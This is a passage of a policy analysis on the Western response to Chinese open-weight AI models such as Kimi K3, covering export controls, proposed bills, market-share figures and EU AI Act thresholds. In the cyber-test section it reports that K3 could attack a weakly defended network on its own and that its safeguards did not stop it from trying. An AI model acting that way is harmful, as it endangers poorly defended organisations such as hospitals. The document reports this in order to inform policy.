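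Officials could have had some of these results much sooner. In Just Security, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The public therefore couldn't see the results while Washington was arguing about R1.

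### Kimi K3 and the cyber test

The ranking that first alarmed Washington about Kimi K3 came from blind comparisons on the website Arena, not from a capability index or a cyber test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on 16 July that developers preferred K3's code for the front end, the part of a website that users see, to that of every leading American model. The next day David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, cited that result and warned that America could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). These votes are good evidence of how well a model builds web pages, but they can't show whether it is dangerous.

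Sacks blamed American rules, objecting to blocked data centres, state regulation and proposals that the federal government approve frontier models before release, according to The Next Web. Within days he was playing down the threat from K3. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "The Kimi Panic needs to stop" because Trump's light regulation was working. He favoured light regulation whether or not he treated K3 as a threat, so no plausible lag would have changed his advice.

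In between, the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and on 23 July the Commerce Department published the joint British and American cyber test, having needed only a week this time. The test's first finding was that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading models.

More worryingly, the same document reports that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network on its own, and that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. UK AISI / CAISI add that four publicly released closed models had already completed the simulated attack, so the ability was no longer rare. The finding about weakly defended networks is more useful to a hospital with an old network than K3's position in the race between companies, and it would be just as true if K3 were a year behind.

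Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on China, focused on the safeguards. His letter to Lutnick of 13 August also cites a lag of three to six months. Few official documents from this dispute give such a figure. Khanna also used the letter to ask about CAISI, which does the measuring. CAISI's new leader had lost the job in April after four days, leaving it without a permanent head, and it had stopped publishing results on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda.

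AISI's own estimate of the lag, four to seven months, has spread mainly through newsletters and opinion pieces. Import AI, which an Anthropic co-founder writes, repeated it in July. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) used it to argue that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority. The lag alone doesn't support that conclusion. A short lag makes open-weight models matter more, but attackers could still download a Chinese model instead of a safer American one.

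### The Entity List

That same week in July, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*. American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to send goods, software or technology to anyone on the Entity List, and the department usually refuses.

The reported plan to list Chinese laboratories would mainly restrict what Americans send to them, rather than what Americans receive from them, such as K3's weights, although GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes it as a way of cutting off American access to their models. A listing would hurt Moonshot's supply of American chips, software and cloud services, the effects that The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3* emphasises. It wouldn't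 remove existing copies of K3, but it might deter cautious American companies from using the model, because they would have to work out whether actions such as sending Moonshot a bug report count as exports.

An interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's blacklist in 2025, but the department held back to avoid angering Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026). As of June 2026, it had added no new names since October, the longest such pause in more than a decade. DeepSeek was accused of helping China's military and trying to get advanced chips through shell companies. The allegations did not concern how capable its models were or how far behind they were.

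The reports on K3 from late July describe a listing only as an option. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers on 2 December to preserve that access. This suggests that American companies still had it and still feared losing it. No official has specified a figure that would settle the matter.

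### Who signed the letter

On 22 July, 179 start-ups wrote to the administration, arguing that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence" and would protect large American companies from competition. Two days later, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, wrote to ask it not to restrict open models. GZERO Media quotes their warning that restrictions would leave critical technology with a few providers.

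The signatories had money at stake. Start-ups want cheap models, Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Microsoft rents out the servers. Meta was about to publish weights again after a period of closed releases. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. (By November, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called him the former chief executive.) These interests don't make the argument about competition wrong, and a customer who can switch hosts is harder to overcharge.

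GZERO Media calls Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that declined to sign. That implies OpenAI and Google signed, although the article doesn't name them. Both sell closed models and also publish open-weight ones, so they can support open release without openly releasing their best models. OpenAI had separately warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models.

Anthropic opposed a blanket ban too. It wanted the government to test powerful models, open or closed, and tighten controls on chips. On 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a post about how little control developers have over weights after releasing them. Anthropic publishes no weights of its own, and both chip controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese rivals. Critics in The Straits Times' article accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of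 trying to eliminate a cheaper technology shortly before selling shares to the public.

Testing is the only part of Anthropic's position where a measurement could change the outcome. Test results can determine whether a model is released if someone decides beforehand which results would allow release and which would block it.

Moonshot denied the distillation charge and credited changes to its model's architecture. China's Ministry of Commerce, in what CSET calls the first direct official reply, threatened to take "all necessary measures" if the United States acted. President Xi had presented Chinese open-weight models that month as a fairer alternative to closed American ones. Chinese officials have an interest in foreigners building on Chinese technology. Three months later, they proposed export licences for China's strongest models.

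### A framework nobody can read, and two bills

In early August the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing the safety of new frontier models. Open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), and the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Press accounts differ on whose open-weight models are exempt.

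If Hess is right, the exemption is backwards for safety, because the government would review models that developers can still patch or switch off and skip those that nobody can recall. A practical defence is that in August, American open-weight models were well behind both the closed frontier and Chinese open-weight models, so a review would have found little that attackers couldn't already download. That defence weakens as American open-weight models improve, as they did with Amazon's Ergo in December. A sensible exemption would stop applying above some level of capability, but the public doesn't know what that level is for this one, if it has one.

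Congress worried more about dependence than about misuse. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton (2026) wrote to Lutnick about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. On 1 September the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the bill aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard because the bill's regular public warnings would cover only models from "foreign adversaries".

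The editorial has a point, though its publisher is hardly neutral. A model's nationality gives a buyer some indication of whose laws its developer must obey, but it is a poor guide to whether the model writes exploits. The reports describe a bill that had advanced but had not become law, and its warnings depend on where a model comes from rather than on any score.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators on a Senate draft bill wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that the draft would override state AI laws. The power to block would matter most for open-weight models, because the government could use it only before the weights were published, but it would be hard to use against a developer in Beijing.

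In October the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a condition on the antitrust exemption that American laboratories want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under its proposal, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, laboratories that claim the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. These models must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions is narrow. The scheme therefore needs a measure of the score gap to the best Chinese open-weight model and an absolute test of danger, and the published lag figures provide neither.

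### Market share instead of lag

On 21 November, Republicans on the House homeland security committee and the House committee on China released a report about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its main figures are about sales. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American token requests in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

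The committees warn that 60% may drastically understate the use of Chinese models, because OpenRouter has no data on private copies. The figure could also overstate their use, since people who use a routing service are often looking for the cheapest model. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories' models produced 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the latest week tracked as of 3 December, but that American models had 81% of the market for AI app downloads in the third quarter.

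A share of tokens isn't a share of money either. Suppose open-weight models handle 60% of the tokens and closed ones 40%, and closed tokens cost ten times as much. Open-weight models then receive

60 / (60 + 40 × 10) = 13%

of the spending. At 30 times the price, they receive less than 5%. A company that worries about lost revenue should look at that second share, and an official who worries about dependence should look at the first.

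The price figures do not necessarily contradict CAISI's finding a year earlier that DeepSeek was behind on cost. CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance, and a low price per token saves little if the model needs many more tokens. The models had also changed since CAISI's comparison.

The committees interviewed or wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5. All three choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Uren finds the report "handwavy" about the specific security risks and notes that DoorDash already treats a model's inputs and outputs as untrusted. He much prefers its recommendation that the United States build up its own open-weight models. The report doesn't tie that recommendation to any level of market share, so it would still apply at 40%.

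### A chip rule with a number in it

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one. On 19 November the Commerce Department introduced an interim rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and will accept comments on it until 18 January 2027.

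Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so companies can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into smaller ones. Most exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need a licence now.

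The rule could lengthen the lag by making the next Kimi model harder to train, but it does nothing about the current one, which can run on a few dozen chips. Any effect on the lag will appear only after many months and will be hard to separate from other influences. The rule also sets no target for the lag that officials could use to decide whether to tighten or relax the rule.

### The European Union counts computation

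The EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, places fewer requirements on some open models. Most developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model are public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

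Many open-weight models probably fail that test because of their licences. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require separate commercial agreements for particular uses or restrict use above a certain number of users. GLM-5.2's licence is permissive enough, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's probably isn't, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement.

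The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", since publishing the weights of a very capable model doesn't make it less dangerous. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities in question if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A common approximation is

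training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the compute threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. Beam uses 23 billion parameters per token and would need about 72 trillion tokens.

Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before training ends, without waiting for benchmark results. But the count is a poor measure of what a model can do. Better methods get more capability from the same computation, and a distilled model can gain abilities with far less computation than the original model needed. The Commission can therefore also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include its benchmark results and number of users.

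The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a developer whose model is above the Act's threshold may argue that it is an exception. A company whose open-weight model trails the frontier by six months might cite that lag. The argument would be weak on safety grounds, because the frontier has advanced a long way since legislators wrote the Act.

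Three governments have now put numbers into rules or drafts that affect open-weight models:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Effect on Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic risk | In force | More than 10^25 training operations | Probably applies |
| China's draft export licence | Draft since 16 October | 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | Would apply, because of its 2.8 trillion parameters |
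| US rule on chips for data centres | In force since 19 November, open for comment | Access for Chinese companies to more than 12 million units of processing performance | None on the published weights; could hinder a successor |

Only the Chinese draft compares a model with others, by whether it ranks in the top ten. That rank doesn't measure how far a model is behind the leader, since the tenth model could be two weeks or a year behind.

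### Advice to defenders

AISI advises defenders to start preparing now. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, had already warned in a May 2025 assessment that attackers were exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. It expected a growing divide between organisations that keep up and a large number that don't.

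Most of the centre's practical advice is old, such as installing updates, controlling who has access and keeping backups. To hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate that many suppliers to the British government need, a company must install fixes for serious flaws within 14 days of their release.

The lag hardly matters for the 14-day limit, which should be compared with the time an attacker needs to turn a fix into an exploit. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours to do this for Firefox. A company that takes the full 14 days to install an update could be exposed for at least 12 of them and still keep its certificate. Shortening the limit would help, but companies would also have to install more updates before anyone had tested them properly, which hospitals and factories avoid for good reasons. The NCSC hasn't said how fast exploits would have to become before it shortens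 the limit.
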